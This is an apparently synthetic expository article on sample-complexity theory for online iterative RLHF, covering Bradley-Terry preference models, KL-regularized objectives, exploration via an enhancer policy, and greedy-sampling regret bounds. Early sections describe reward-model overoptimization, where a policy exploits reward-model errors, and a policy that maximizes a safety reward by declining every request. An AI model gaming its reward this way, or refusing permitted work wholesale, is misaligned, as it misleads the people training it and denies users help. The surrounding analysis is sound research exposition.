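# Sample-complexity guarantees for online iterative RLHF and the assumptions behind them

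## Online iterative RLHF as a statistical learning problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model to many such comparisons. This second network scores an answer to a prompt, and the developer then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, where the developer has only an existing dataset, from online RLHF, where the developer keeps collecting comparisons during training.

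Online iterative RLHF organizes the collection into rounds:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two answers to each, both from the current language model or one from it and one from a companion model.
2. Ask labellers which answer in each pair is better.
3. Refit the reward model, usually on the new comparisons together with the old ones.
4. Update the language model against the refitted reward model, then go back to step 1.

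Large developers have collected preference data iteratively for years. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) mentions weekly rounds in the projects behind Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2, with crowdworkers comparing responses from each new model. Lambert's *Preference Data* counts 14 stages of collection for Llama 2 and puts a fairly small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but reward-model training commonly keeps only which answer won. Developers therefore pay a lot for each bit of preference data, so it is natural to measure sample complexity by the number of comparisons.

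Online iterative RLHF goes back to the labellers during training because a reward model fitted only once becomes misleading as the language model is trained to score highly on it. The learned score keeps rising, while people's actual approval rises for a while and then often falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimization. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, attribute it to the updated language model producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Good average accuracy doesn't prevent this because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, optimization concentrates on the answers that the reward model overrates.

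Retraining on the new answers is the obvious remedy, but it might not work. New comparisons correct the reward model on the answers the language model gives now, and the next update could lead to answers where the reward model has different errors. In a simulation by Wolf and colleagues, four rounds narrowed the gap between learned and true reward without closing it. Four rounds can't show where the process ends up, but a theorem could. If the loop provably reaches a near-optimal policy after a stated number of comparisons, then overoptimization is a shortage of data, and a developer can fix it by collecting that many comparisons. Whether this holds with real labellers depends on the theorem's assumptions about them.

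### Prompts, preferences and the objective

Formally, a prompt x comes from a fixed distribution d. The language model is a policy π, which gives each answer a to the prompt a probability π(a|x). A whole answer counts as one action, and no state carries over from one prompt to the next. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the algorithm repeatedly sees a context, picks an action and learns a little about how good the action was. In RLHF it learns very little, because labellers report only which of two answers they prefer, not a reward.

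To connect labels to rewards, the theory assumes that a true reward function r\* exists and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a¹ beats a² | x) = σ(r\*(x, a¹) − r\*(x, a²)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic formula from a model of how labellers choose. The labeller perceives each answer's reward as its true value plus random noise, and picks the answer that seems better. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities follow the logistic formula exactly. The model therefore allows labellers to be inconsistent, but assumes that their inconsistency follows a particular pattern.

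An answer with reward 1 beats an answer with reward 0.5 about 62% of the time, and an answer with reward 0 about 73% of the time. Xiong and colleagues restrict r\* to the range from 0 to 1. Under this assumption, labellers never prefer one answer to another more than about 73% of the time, though real labellers presumably agree more than that on some pairs. A wider range is allowed in principle, but it can weaken the guarantees. The bounds in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) include a constant that can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

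The probability of each comparison label depends only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change any label probability. This is harmless because the best policy also depends only on these differences.

That best policy is the one that maximizes

J(π) = E[r\*(x, a)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))],

where the expectations run over prompts from d and answers from π. The reference policy π₀ is the model as it stood before RLHF. The KL divergence is the average, over answers from π, of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)); it is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The weight β > 0 sets the price of moving away. (Notation varies: Xiong and colleagues write η for this β, and some later papers use η for 1/β.) One reason for the penalty is that a pure reward maximizer gives the same top-scoring answer every time. Xiong and colleagues mention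 the policy that maximizes a "safety reward" by declining to answer anything.

The maximizer has a closed form, which the literature calls the Gibbs policy:

π\*(a|x) = π₀(a|x) · exp(r\*(x, a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add to 1. Take one prompt with three possible answers:

| Answer | π₀ | Reward | exp(reward/β) at β = 0.5 | Product with π₀ | π\* at β = 0.5 | π\* at β = 0.1 |
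|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.28 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 0.980 |
| Sum | 1 | | | 2.154 | 1 | 1 |

With β = 0.5, the best policy gives C a probability of only 34%, less than B, even though labellers like C most. Its value J is 0.384, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy. A policy that always answers C earns the full reward of 1, but the distance penalty of 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15 reduces its value to −0.15, which is worse than leaving the reference policy untrained. With β = 0.1, the penalty is small enough that the best policy gives C nearly all the probability.

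The developer doesn't know r\*, so the algorithm puts the fitted reward into the same formula. In the idealized problem, all error comes from the difference between the fitted reward and r\*.

### How theorists measure success

The gap of a policy π is J(π\*) − J(π). In the example with β = 0.5, the reference policy has a gap of 0.134. A policy is ε-optimal if its gap is at most ε. Sample complexity is the number of comparisons sufficient for the algorithm to find an ε-optimal policy with high probability.

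Regret adds up the gaps along the way. If the algorithm uses policies π₁, …, π_T in rounds 1 to T, then

Regret(T) = Σₜ [J(π\*) − J(πₜ)].

When two different policies supply the two answers, regret commonly includes only one of them, so the other can explore without adding to it. Li and colleagues judge training by the final policy's suboptimality gap, because a bad intermediate model harms no one. They judge deployment by regret, because users receive the answers the algorithm learns from.

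A regret bound implies a sample-complexity bound. Regret(T)/T is the average gap over the T rounds. At least one round's policy must do as well as this average, and a policy picked uniformly at random from the rounds does so in expectation. The algorithm can therefore stop once Regret(T)/T falls below ε. Suppose ε = 0.01 and each round uses one comparison. If regret grows like 10√T, this takes a million comparisons, but if it grows like 10 log T, it takes about 9,100. That difference is why so much effort has gone into getting logarithmic regret. The averaging argument doesn't identify which round produced a good policy, so Xiong and colleagues' algorithm uses a validation set to choose among the policies.

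Without restrictions on r\*, neither quantity can be small, because a comparison between two answers would give no information about a third. Theorists therefore fix a class of candidate reward functions and assume that it contains r\*, which is called realizability. Xiong and colleagues take rewards that are linear in d known features of the prompt and answer (d here is a number, not the prompt distribution). Only d coefficients are then unknown, and the comparison count depends on d instead of the enormous number of possible answers. If realizability fails, more data removes only part of the error. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies the assumption to the best policy and notes that an additive error term remains when it fails.

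Coverage is the extent to which the data contains answers like those π\* would give, which matters because the fitted reward has to be right on those answers. A crude measure is the largest ratio π\*(a|x)/π(a|x), where π is the policy that supplied the data. In the table, where π₀ supplies the data, the ratio is 3.4 at β = 0.5 and 9.8 at β = 0.1. For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio cannot exceed exp(1/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 0.5 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Kim and colleagues use a finer measure that compares how widely answers from the two policies spread in feature space, and it can be far smaller than the ratio.

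Online iterative RLHF can fail when coverage is poor, even if labellers behave perfectly. If π₀ gives the best answer a probability of one in a million and the algorithm only samples from its current policy, labellers may go about a million samples without seeing that answer, and their labels will contain no evidence that it exists. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) use this problem to argue for deliberate exploration, which gives the algorithm an explicit incentive to try answers whose reward is still uncertain.

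### The standing assumptions

The guarantees differ in their algorithms and their rates, but they start from much the same list.

- Every round draws its prompts independently from the same distribution d.
- The reference policy π₀ never changes. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, also require it to give every answer some positive probability, so that the KL term stays finite. Resetting the reference to last round's model would be a different problem, because the penalty would then limit each step but not the total distance.
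- The true reward has known bounds, usually 0 and 1.
- Realizability holds.
- Label noise is independent: given the prompt and the pair, the label doesn't depend on anything that happened earlier.
- The label law is fixed. Given a prompt and two answers, the probability of each label is the same in every round and under every policy.
- Policy optimization is exact. Xiong and colleagues posit a "policy improvement oracle" that returns the Gibbs policy for any reward function. Practical training algorithms only approximate it.

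A changing label law is more worrying than inexact optimization. Inexact optimization adds a separate error, much as a failure of realizability does, and a small violation plausibly does little harm. But r\* defines J, and J defines π\*, the gap and the regret, so if r\* changes, the target in the theorem's guarantee changes too. Papers seldom explicitly list the assumption that the label law is fixed. It is implicit in the notation, because r\* has no index for the round or the policy.

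Wang and colleagues state independent noise and a fixed law in a single sentence, but the first can hold without the second. If labellers decide every comparison afresh but their standards drift from month to month, the noise is independent and the law changes.

Liu and colleagues observe that the standard formula treats all annotators as sharing one preference mechanism, which they plainly don't. The label law can still be fixed if each comparison goes to a random member of a stable pool, because the chance of each label then stays constant however much the members disagree. But the Bradley-Terry formula may fail, since an average of several people's logistic curves generally isn't a logistic curve in any single reward. General preference models avoid this difficulty because they don't use a reward function. The label law itself changes if the pool's make-up changes, for example when the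 vendor hires new people between batches.

### Changed comparisons and changed judgements

A language model in this loop influences its own training data, and it can do so in two ways. The probability of a single record in round t makes them easy to separate:

d(x) · πₜ¹(a¹|x) · πₜ²(a²|x) · P(y | x, a¹, a²).

Here y is the label, and πₜ¹ and πₜ² are the policies that supply the two answers. When the developer updates the model, the two middle factors change, so labellers see different pairs (changed comparisons). The last factor describes how labellers judge a given pair. It changes if contact with the model leads labellers to give, on average, a different verdict on the same two answers to the same prompt (changed judgements). The guarantees cover changed comparisons, but they assume a fixed label law, which rules out changed judgements.

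Changing which pairs are compared between rounds doesn't harm the fit, because the reward model estimates the probability of a label given the pair, and that probability doesn't depend on how the pair was chosen. Comparisons from round 1 and round 20 are therefore evidence about the same r\*, and the algorithm can pool them in one likelihood. The choice of pairs affects only where the estimate is precise. Because that choice depends on earlier labels, the records aren't independent samples. But given its pair, each label is still independent of the earlier data, and the statistical arguments can use this conditional independence instead.

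The policy's drift away from the original training data, which ruins a reward model fitted only once, makes repeated fitting efficient. Kim and colleagues describe a coverage improvement principle in which a large enough batch moves the policy closer to π\*, so its answers become more like those of π\* and the next batch is more informative than the last.

Pooling old and new comparisons gives a wrong estimate if labellers' judgements change. In the earlier example, answers A and B have rewards 0 and 0.5, so labellers prefer B 62% of the time. Suppose that after some months with the deployed model they have tired of B's style and now prefer it only 38% of the time. Pooling equal numbers of old and new comparisons gives an even split, so the algorithm fits a reward difference of zero, which matches neither the old preferences nor the new ones. More data in the same proportions makes the estimate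 more precise but not more accurate. Discarding the old comparisons would fix this case, but the new ones would also go out of date if the next model shifted opinion again.

The prompt distribution could also depend on the model, for instance if users bring harder questions to a better assistant. The standing assumptions exclude this too, though it seems the milder problem, because the old comparisons remain valid evidence about r\* while the mix of prompts on which the policy has to do well changes.

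*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists prolonged interaction with the system among the reasons why annotators' preferences may change over time, along with cultural context, task requirements and expertise. It raises changed judgements as a possibility but doesn't measure them. Many experiments on the loop can't measure them either, because they involve no people. Wolf and colleagues take their labels from a large frozen reward model that stands in for human judgement, as do Xiong and colleagues in their main experiments. A frozen model satisfies the fixed label law by construction. Wolf and colleagues do connect their loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they face, but they consider changes in the distribution of prompts and answers, which are changed comparisons rather than changed judgements.

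## Xiong et al.'s guarantee for learning with deliberate exploration

Xiong and colleagues first posted their paper in December 2023, and it appeared at ICML in 2024. Earlier algorithms that provably learn from comparisons typically maximized reward alone. Xiong and colleagues instead analysed the KL-regularized objective J that developers use. They proved that the loop can find a near-optimal policy and bounded the number of comparisons it needs. Later work has kept much of their setup. For example, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still assumes Bradley-Terry labels and rewards that are linear in known features.

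### Linear rewards

The linear reward is a weighted sum of the d known features:

r_θ(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩ = θ₁φ₁(x, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(x, a).

The algorithm is given the feature map φ but not the weights. Realizability means that some weight vector θ\* gives exactly r\*. Feature vectors have length at most 1 and weight vectors at most B.

Practical reward models have a similar structure. A large network turns the prompt and answer into a vector of features, and a final layer, often linear, converts it into a score. But developers usually train the whole network, so the features change along with the final layer's weights. The linear assumption therefore roughly means assuming that the earlier layers already produce the right features.

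A label depends on θ\* only through the feature difference z = φ(x, a¹) − φ(x, a²), because labellers prefer a¹ with probability σ(⟨θ\*, z⟩). How much the label reveals depends on the slope of the logistic curve σ. The curve is steep near zero and flat far from it. An answer that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8% of the time, so it takes a lot of labels to tell 5 from 6. The theorem accounts for this with the constant

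γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

which is the slope at a reward difference of B. The comparison count is proportional to 1/γ², which is about 26 for B = 1 and about 22,600 for B = 5.

Some of that growth comes from conservative analysis. The proof applies the slope at B to every pair, even if most pairs have similar rewards, and doesn't account for labels being less noisy when rewards differ widely. However, γ is too large for the stated limits on features and weights, which allow reward differences of up to 2B, where the curve is flatter still. It is correct only if differences stay within B.

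### The main agent and the enhancer

Each round uses two policies, which Xiong and colleagues call the main agent and the enhancer. The main agent, π¹, is the Gibbs policy for the current maximum-likelihood estimate of the reward. It doesn't adjust that estimate for uncertainty, and it doesn't explore. The enhancer, π², supplies the other answer in each pair, solely to make the comparisons informative. The theorem's guarantee applies only to the main agent, so the enhancer can give answers whose estimated reward is low.

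To decide what is informative, the algorithm keeps a d × d matrix that records which feature differences labellers have already seen:

Σ = λI + (1/m) · (sum of z zᵀ over past comparisons),

where m is the number of comparisons per round and λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty of a feature difference v is ‖v‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

Suppose there are two features, politeness and detail, with one comparison per round and λ = 1. In 99 past comparisons, the answers differed by 1 in politeness and by 0 in detail. Σ is then diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so a difference of 1 has uncertainty 1/√100 = 0.1 in politeness and 1 in detail. The enhancer would therefore look for answers that differ from the main agent's in detail. This uncertainty depends only on which pairs labellers have seen, not on how they judged them.

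For two policies, write U(π, π′) for the uncertainty of the difference between their average feature vectors, averaged over the round's prompts. The enhancer is the policy with the largest U(π¹, π²) among those that satisfy

β · KL(π² ‖ π¹) ≤ w · U(π¹, π²),

where the KL divergence is an average over prompts. The multiplier w converts uncertainty into a bound on reward error, and the algorithm can compute it in advance. (The paper writes β for w and η for the KL weight.) The condition lets the enhancer move away from the main agent only as far as the information is worth. At least one policy always satisfies it, because the main agent itself gives zero on both sides.

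This is the paper's Option II, for a developer who starts with little or no useful data. Option I, for when a diverse offline dataset is available, omits the search and uses a fixed reference policy, usually π₀, as the enhancer.

### How many comparisons

Theorem 3 covers Option II. Set the batch size to m = d/(γ²ε²) and run about d log d rounds. Then, with high probability, there is a round t₀ whose main agent satisfies

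J(π\*) − J(π¹) ≲ ε − β · E[KL(π\* ‖ π¹)].

The sign ≲ hides constants and logarithms. The total number of comparisons is of order d²/(γ²ε²), again up to logarithms.

More exactly, the number of rounds T has to satisfy T ≥ d log T. The paper defines T as the smallest such number. Taken literally this would be 1, since log 1 = 0, but the proof needs the larger solution. For d = 10 it is 36. With ε = 0.1 and all hidden constants set to 1, the theorem gives:

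| | B = 1 | B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/γ² | 26 | 22,600 |
| Comparisons per round | 26,000 | 22.6 million |
| Rounds | 36 | 36 |
| Total | 930,000 | 815 million |

A large developer could collect the first total. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons while training Llama 2, according to Xiong et al., and started from 1.5 million open-source ones. But a reward model with ten features is tiny, and real ones use vectors with thousands of entries. With d = 4,000 and B = 1, the formula gives over 40 billion comparisons before any logarithmic factor. An accuracy of 0.1 isn't demanding either, since the untrained reference policy in the three-answer example has a gap of only 0.134.

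The theorem is not much use for setting a labelling budget, because it gives an upper bound and real problems may need far fewer comparisons. It is more useful for seeing how the bound scales: halving ε or doubling d quadruples the number of comparisons. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible answers or on the coverage of π₀. Poor coverage by π₀ is what makes an algorithm that only samples from its current policy fail.

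Collecting comparisons in large batches adds little to the total number needed. The paper also analyses a version that refits after every comparison and has regret of order d√T/γ. This version also needs about d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, by the averaging argument that turns regret into sample complexity. In the example with B = 1, batching reduces the number of refits from hundreds of thousands to 36. At the weekly pace of the Claude and Llama 2 projects, 36 rounds would take more than eight months, and θ\* has to stay the same throughout.

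In the one-at-a-time version, the bound covers both the main agent's regret and the average regret of the two policies. The enhancer's KL limit helps the people who read the answers here, because the enhancer can't be much worse than the main agent unless there is a lot to learn from its answers. That happens less often as data accumulates.

### How the proof works

The starting point is an exact formula for the gap. If π̂ is the Gibbs policy for an estimate θ̂, then

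J(π\*) − J(π̂) = E⟨θ̂ − θ\*, φ(x, π̂) − φ(x, π\*)⟩ − β · E[KL(π\* ‖ π̂)],

where φ(x, π) is the average feature vector of π's answers to x.

We can check this with the three-answer example and β = 0.5. Before it receives any comparisons, the algorithm might estimate every reward as 0, which makes its policy π₀. The first term is the average true reward under π\* minus the average under π₀, or 0.532 − 0.25 = 0.282. Subtracting the KL term, 0.148, leaves 0.134, which matches the gap we calculated directly earlier.

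In the formula, J scores each round's policy with the same fixed parameter θ\*, and π\* is the best policy for θ\*.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then splits the first term into a product:

first term ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ · U(π̂, π\*).

The first factor measures how wrong the estimate is on past comparisons, and the second measures how far the difference between π̂ and π\* lies outside what those comparisons cover. The rest of the proof bounds them separately.

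For the maximum-likelihood estimate, the squared errors in the estimated reward differences, summed over all the pairs that labellers have already judged, total at most about d/γ², however many comparisons there are. In the example with d = 10 and B = 1, this bound is about 259. Spread over a batch of 26,000 comparisons, it gives a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1, which equals ε and explains the choice of batch size. In the normalized units of Σ, the first factor is at most w, and w is about ε.

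The total stays bounded because the difference between each label and the probability that θ\* assigns to it averages zero, whichever pair the algorithm chose. Over many comparisons these differences mostly cancel, so the likelihood peaks near θ\*. The curvature of the likelihood, which enters the bound through γ, limits how far the peak can be from θ\*. No other step relies more on the parameter being fixed, because the differences cancel across pooled rounds only if they average zero at the same θ\* in every round.

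**From π\* to the enhancer.** The second factor contains π\*, which the algorithm doesn't know. But π\* is optimal, so the gap can't be negative, and the formula for the gap therefore implies

β · KL(π\* ‖ π¹) ≤ w · U(π¹, π\*).

This is the enhancer's KL limit with π\* in place of π², so with high probability π\* is among the policies that the enhancer chooses from. The enhancer picks the one whose difference from π¹ is most uncertain, so U(π¹, π²) is at least as large as U(π¹, π\*). Once there is little uncertainty about the pairs that labellers see, there is also little about the difference between the main agent and the optimum.

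The parameter θ\* has to be fixed for two reasons. The estimate has to be close to the same θ\* that makes π\* optimal, and a single π\* has to lie in the enhancer's set in all 36 rounds.

**The elliptical potential lemma.** It remains to show that U(π¹, π²) can't stay large. Each time labellers compare answers in an unfamiliar direction, Σ grows in that direction and the same comparison becomes less surprising. The proof tracks this growth with the logarithm of the determinant of Σ. A round with uncertainty u raises it by at least log(1 + u²). Because feature differences have bounded length, the total rise over T rounds is at most about d · log(1 + T/(λd)). At least one round must be no worse than average, so in some round t₀

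log(1 + u²) ≤ (d/T) · log(1 + T/(λd)).

With d = 10, T = 36, λ = 0.01 and feature differences of length at most 1, the right-hand side is about 1.64, so u is at most about 2. With far fewer rounds than d log d, the bound on u would be much weaker, because the enhancer might not yet have reached some directions.

Another form of the lemma limits how many times the uncertainty can be large. If d = 10 and λ = 1, the uncertainty of the next comparison can exceed 0.5 at most 228 times, even in an infinite sequence. For nonlinear reward functions, the eluder dimension replaces d. It measures how many times a learner that has fitted all earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one.

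θ\* plays no part in this lemma. It is a fact about sequences of vectors, and it would hold if labellers answered at random. A change in preferences would leave the algorithm just as convinced that it had explored enough.

Multiplying the two factors shows that the gap in round t₀ is at most w times u, which is about 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 in the example. This bound equals ε up to a constant that the theorem omits. Replacing averages over the prompt distribution with averages over the prompts in a batch adds some smaller terms, and this replacement requires every round to draw its prompts from the same distribution. Combining the factors this way doesn't use θ\* in any new way, but it relies on all the earlier uses.

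The KL term in the formula only lowers the gap, and the proof makes no use of it in reaching the comparison count.

### Relying on offline data

Option I needs a different way of handling π\*, because its second policy, π_ref, is fixed and isn't chosen to explore where uncertainty is high. The proof of Theorem 2 divides the difference between the main agent and π\* into two parts: the difference between the main agent and π_ref, and the difference between π_ref and π\*. Labellers compare the main agent with π_ref in every round, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds the first part. The offline data has to cover the second.

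A constant C_cov measures how well it does so, with smaller values for better coverage. When the offline dataset is about as large as the online one, as with Llama 2, the total number of comparisons is of order

(d² + d · C_cov²)/(γ²ε²).

If all the offline comparisons were in the direction from π_ref to π\*, C_cov² would be about 1 and would hardly matter. If only one in a thousand were in that direction and the others gave no information about it, C_cov² would be about 1,000. With d = 10, the count would then be about 100 times what Option II needs. The bound is conservative because it ignores any improvement in coverage of π\* from the online comparisons. Xiong and colleagues expect such an improvement because the main agent's answers become more like those of π\* during training.

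Even so, comparing answers against a fixed reference policy can reveal little about which is best. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct an example with three answers. Suppose their rewards are 0, 8 and 10, and the reference policy nearly always gives the worst one. The other two both beat it more than 99.9% of the time, so the labels hardly help to decide between them. Comparing those two directly would quickly show which is better, because the best answer beats the second-best about 88% of the time.

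Li and Yan prove that a method which always takes one answer from the reference policy can stay suboptimal in such cases for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the reward range. The result is limited, since the failure is only guaranteed to have a probability of at least 1/64 and the guaranteed shortfall is only 0.01. It is consistent with Theorem 2, whose factor 1/γ² is enormous when rewards differ this much. It also illustrates an advantage of Option II, which measures uncertainty between the same two policies whose answers labellers will compare. Li and Yan find a related fault in algorithms that seek answers whose reward is uncertain relative to one policy but then have labellers compare two answers from another.

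### From the theorem to a working system

Theorem 3 guarantees a good main agent in at least one round, but not necessarily the last, because a late update could still move the main agent towards answers that labellers have rarely compared. The theorem's count excludes the validation comparisons needed to identify the good round. If people did the validation, their win rates would also measure something slightly different from J, because a win rate counts narrow and overwhelming wins equally.

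Exact policy optimization is hard to achieve too. Drawing answers from π₀ and accepting each with a probability that depends on its reward can sample from the Gibbs policy exactly. But Xiong et al. calculate that when the average sample's reward is 1 below the best answer's and β = 0.1, this method accepts only about one answer in 22,000. They suggest lowering the KL weight in stages. With 11 stages, each would accept about 40% of the answers it draws, provided the previous stage had reached its target. In practice, each stage trains a new model on the accepted answers, which reintroduces approximation error.

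The enhancer is even harder to build. There is a short formula for the uncertainty of a linear reward, but none for a neural network, and Xiong and colleagues call estimating a network's uncertainty an open problem. They list several heuristics that developers use to get two different answers. Anthropic paired models from different stages of the same training run, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

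Another heuristic is best-of-n sampling, which Xiong and colleagues use with n = 8 in their larger experiment. The main agent writes n answers to a prompt, and the enhancer's answer is the one the reward model scores highest. This keeps the enhancer close to the main agent, since the KL divergence between them is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8, but it ignores the uncertainty. If the reward model underrates some kind of answer, labellers will see fewer answers of that kind and the mistake may persist. A system with this substitute may work well, but Theorem 3 doesn't apply to it.

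Many online systems don't explore deliberately. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes standard sampling as passive because it relies on the language model's own randomness. The paper mentions elliptical potentials, Bayesian models and epistemic neural networks (networks that represent the uncertainty in their predictions) among the proposed ways to estimate uncertainty.

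*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a working enhancer. The Google DeepMind team attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to a shared reward model with about nine billion parameters. Each network estimates the reward, and the spread between the estimates stands in for the uncertainty. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm selects the pair on which the networks disagree most about which answer will win. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The networks disagree least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair that would waste a label, and most about "positive" and "Neutral."

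With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. Not all of the gain comes from exploration, because the system also updates both models continually, and Asghari and colleagues report large gains from that alone. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extrapolating from fitted curves.

The result supports the idea behind the enhancer more than Theorem 3. Both answers in a pair come from the current language model, so the method can only choose among answers it already gives fairly often. The KL penalty pulls the model towards a moving average of its own recent versions instead of a fixed π₀, so the objective differs from J. The labels come from a simulator, a larger reward model that feeds the Bradley-Terry formula, so θ\*, or its nonlinear equivalent, is fixed by design.

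Dropping the enhancer would be a simpler way around the missing uncertainty estimate. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that this can work and uses the KL regularization to get a better regret rate than √T.

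## Guarantees for greedy sampling without deliberate exploration

Xiong and colleagues' proof does not use the KL term in the formula for the gap. Later papers use it to show that the number of comparisons grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and that the algorithm works without an enhancer or any other bonus for uncertainty. Without such a bonus, however, the guarantee is very weak when β is small.

### The KL penalty makes small errors cheap

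The gap of any policy π is β times its KL divergence from the best policy:

J(π\*) − J(π) = β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π\*(·|x))].

Suppose π is the Gibbs policy for a fitted reward that is wrong by a small amount e. Its log-probabilities are then wrong by roughly e/β. The KL divergence grows with the square of that error, so the gap is at most of order e²/β. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, suppose the reward model gets A and B right but underrates C:

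| C underrated by | Probability of C (best: 0.343) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.259 | 0.0082 |
| 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.0022 |
| 0.05 | 0.321 | 0.0006 |

Each time the error halves, the gap falls to about a quarter.

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer. A small error then either does no harm or makes the policy switch to a worse answer, which lowers the reward by the full difference between the two answers. If the reward model overrates an answer by 0.1, the policy can lose almost 0.1 in reward, and halving the error only halves this worst-case loss.

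With n comparisons, the squared error of the fitted reward typically shrinks like 1/n. A loss proportional to the error therefore shrinks like 1/√n, so reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. If the loss is instead proportional to the squared error, it shrinks like 1/n, and the number of comparisons needed falls to order 1/ε.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, were the first to prove a 1/ε bound for this problem. If π̂ is the Gibbs policy for a fitted reward r̂, their key lemma is

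J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/β) · E[(r̂(x, a) − r\*(x, a))²],

where the answers a come from the Gibbs policy for some reward function between r̂ and r\*. The catch is that the algorithm never samples from this intermediate policy. Something else has to ensure that the comparisons cover its answers.

### Two stages of comparisons

Zhao and colleagues get this coverage from the reference policy. Their algorithm collects comparisons in two stages:

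1. Labellers compare answers from π₀, and the developer fits a first reward model and computes its Gibbs policy.
2. Labellers compare answers from that policy, and the developer refits the reward model to the comparisons from both stages. The Gibbs policy for the second fit is the output.

The first stage is large enough to bring the reward error below β on every answer. An error of that size can change an answer's probability only by a constant factor, so the intermediate policy in the lemma gives each answer at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as the first-stage policy does. The second-stage comparisons therefore cover the answers that the intermediate policy is likely to give.

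Up to constants and logarithms, the two stages need

e^B · D²/β² and e^B · 1/(βε)

comparisons, where B bounds the rewards and D² measures the coverage of π₀. To get D², take two candidate reward functions that differ by a given average squared amount on answers from π₀, and ask how much they could differ on a single answer. (For comparisons, the definition first removes any constant shift in reward, which labels can't reveal.) With d linear features, a well-spread π₀ can have D² of order d.

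Only the number of comparisons in the first stage depends on coverage, and that number doesn't depend on ε. In earlier bounds, the coverage constant multiplied the total number of comparisons. With β = 0.1, D² = 10 and the factor e^B left out, the formulas give 1,000 comparisons for the first stage. For the second stage, they give 1,000 when ε = 0.01 and 10,000 when ε = 0.001.

Good coverage is still a strong requirement. If π₀ gives some answer a probability of one in a million, and other answers give no information about its reward, D² is of order a million. The first stage then needs about 100 million comparisons at β = 0.1. Xiong and colleagues' enhancer is designed to avoid this dependence on π₀. The two-stage method doesn't avoid it, but needs only two batches of labels, compared with 36 rounds in the earlier example, and the developer doesn't have to update the language model while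 labellers work.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for ε below 1/256 and β below 1/4, some problems require on the order of min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} comparisons. The faster rate therefore applies only when ε is smaller than β. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) shows that the rate also changes at ε = β in multi-step decision problems, with upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. Those problems have known rewards and no labellers, so the change comes from the KL-regularized objective, not from preference data.

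The switch matters to a developer who cares only about reward and treats the penalty as a technical device. To get within ε of the highest possible reward, that developer must set β to about ε or smaller, which, as Liu notes, brings back the 1/ε² rate. The improvement over that rate helps only a developer who wants π\*, the policy that is optimal with the penalty included.

### Logarithmic regret with a bonus

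The two-stage bound concerns only the final policy. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, with Xiong now among the authors, bound the regret along the way and drop the coverage condition. After each answer their algorithm refits the reward by least squares, adds a bonus that is larger for answers unlike those it has already tried, and uses the Gibbs policy for the sum. Its regret is at most of order

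(1/β) · d · log(NT),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is now the eluder dimension of that class.

The bonus lets the analysis replace the intermediate policy with the one the algorithm uses. It is large enough that, with high probability, the estimate plus the bonus is at least the true reward for every answer. When all the errors have the same sign, the lemma's bound is largest at the optimistic end of the line between the two reward functions, which corresponds to the algorithm's policy. The relevant errors are then on answers the algorithm samples and learns from, and the eluder dimension bounds the sum of the squared errors.

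Adding up the squared errors, rather than the errors themselves as earlier proofs did, changes the bound from √T to log T. Suppose the error after t rounds is 1/√t. Over a million rounds, the errors add up to about 2,000, which is 2√T, while their squares, 1/t, add up to about 14, which is close to log T.

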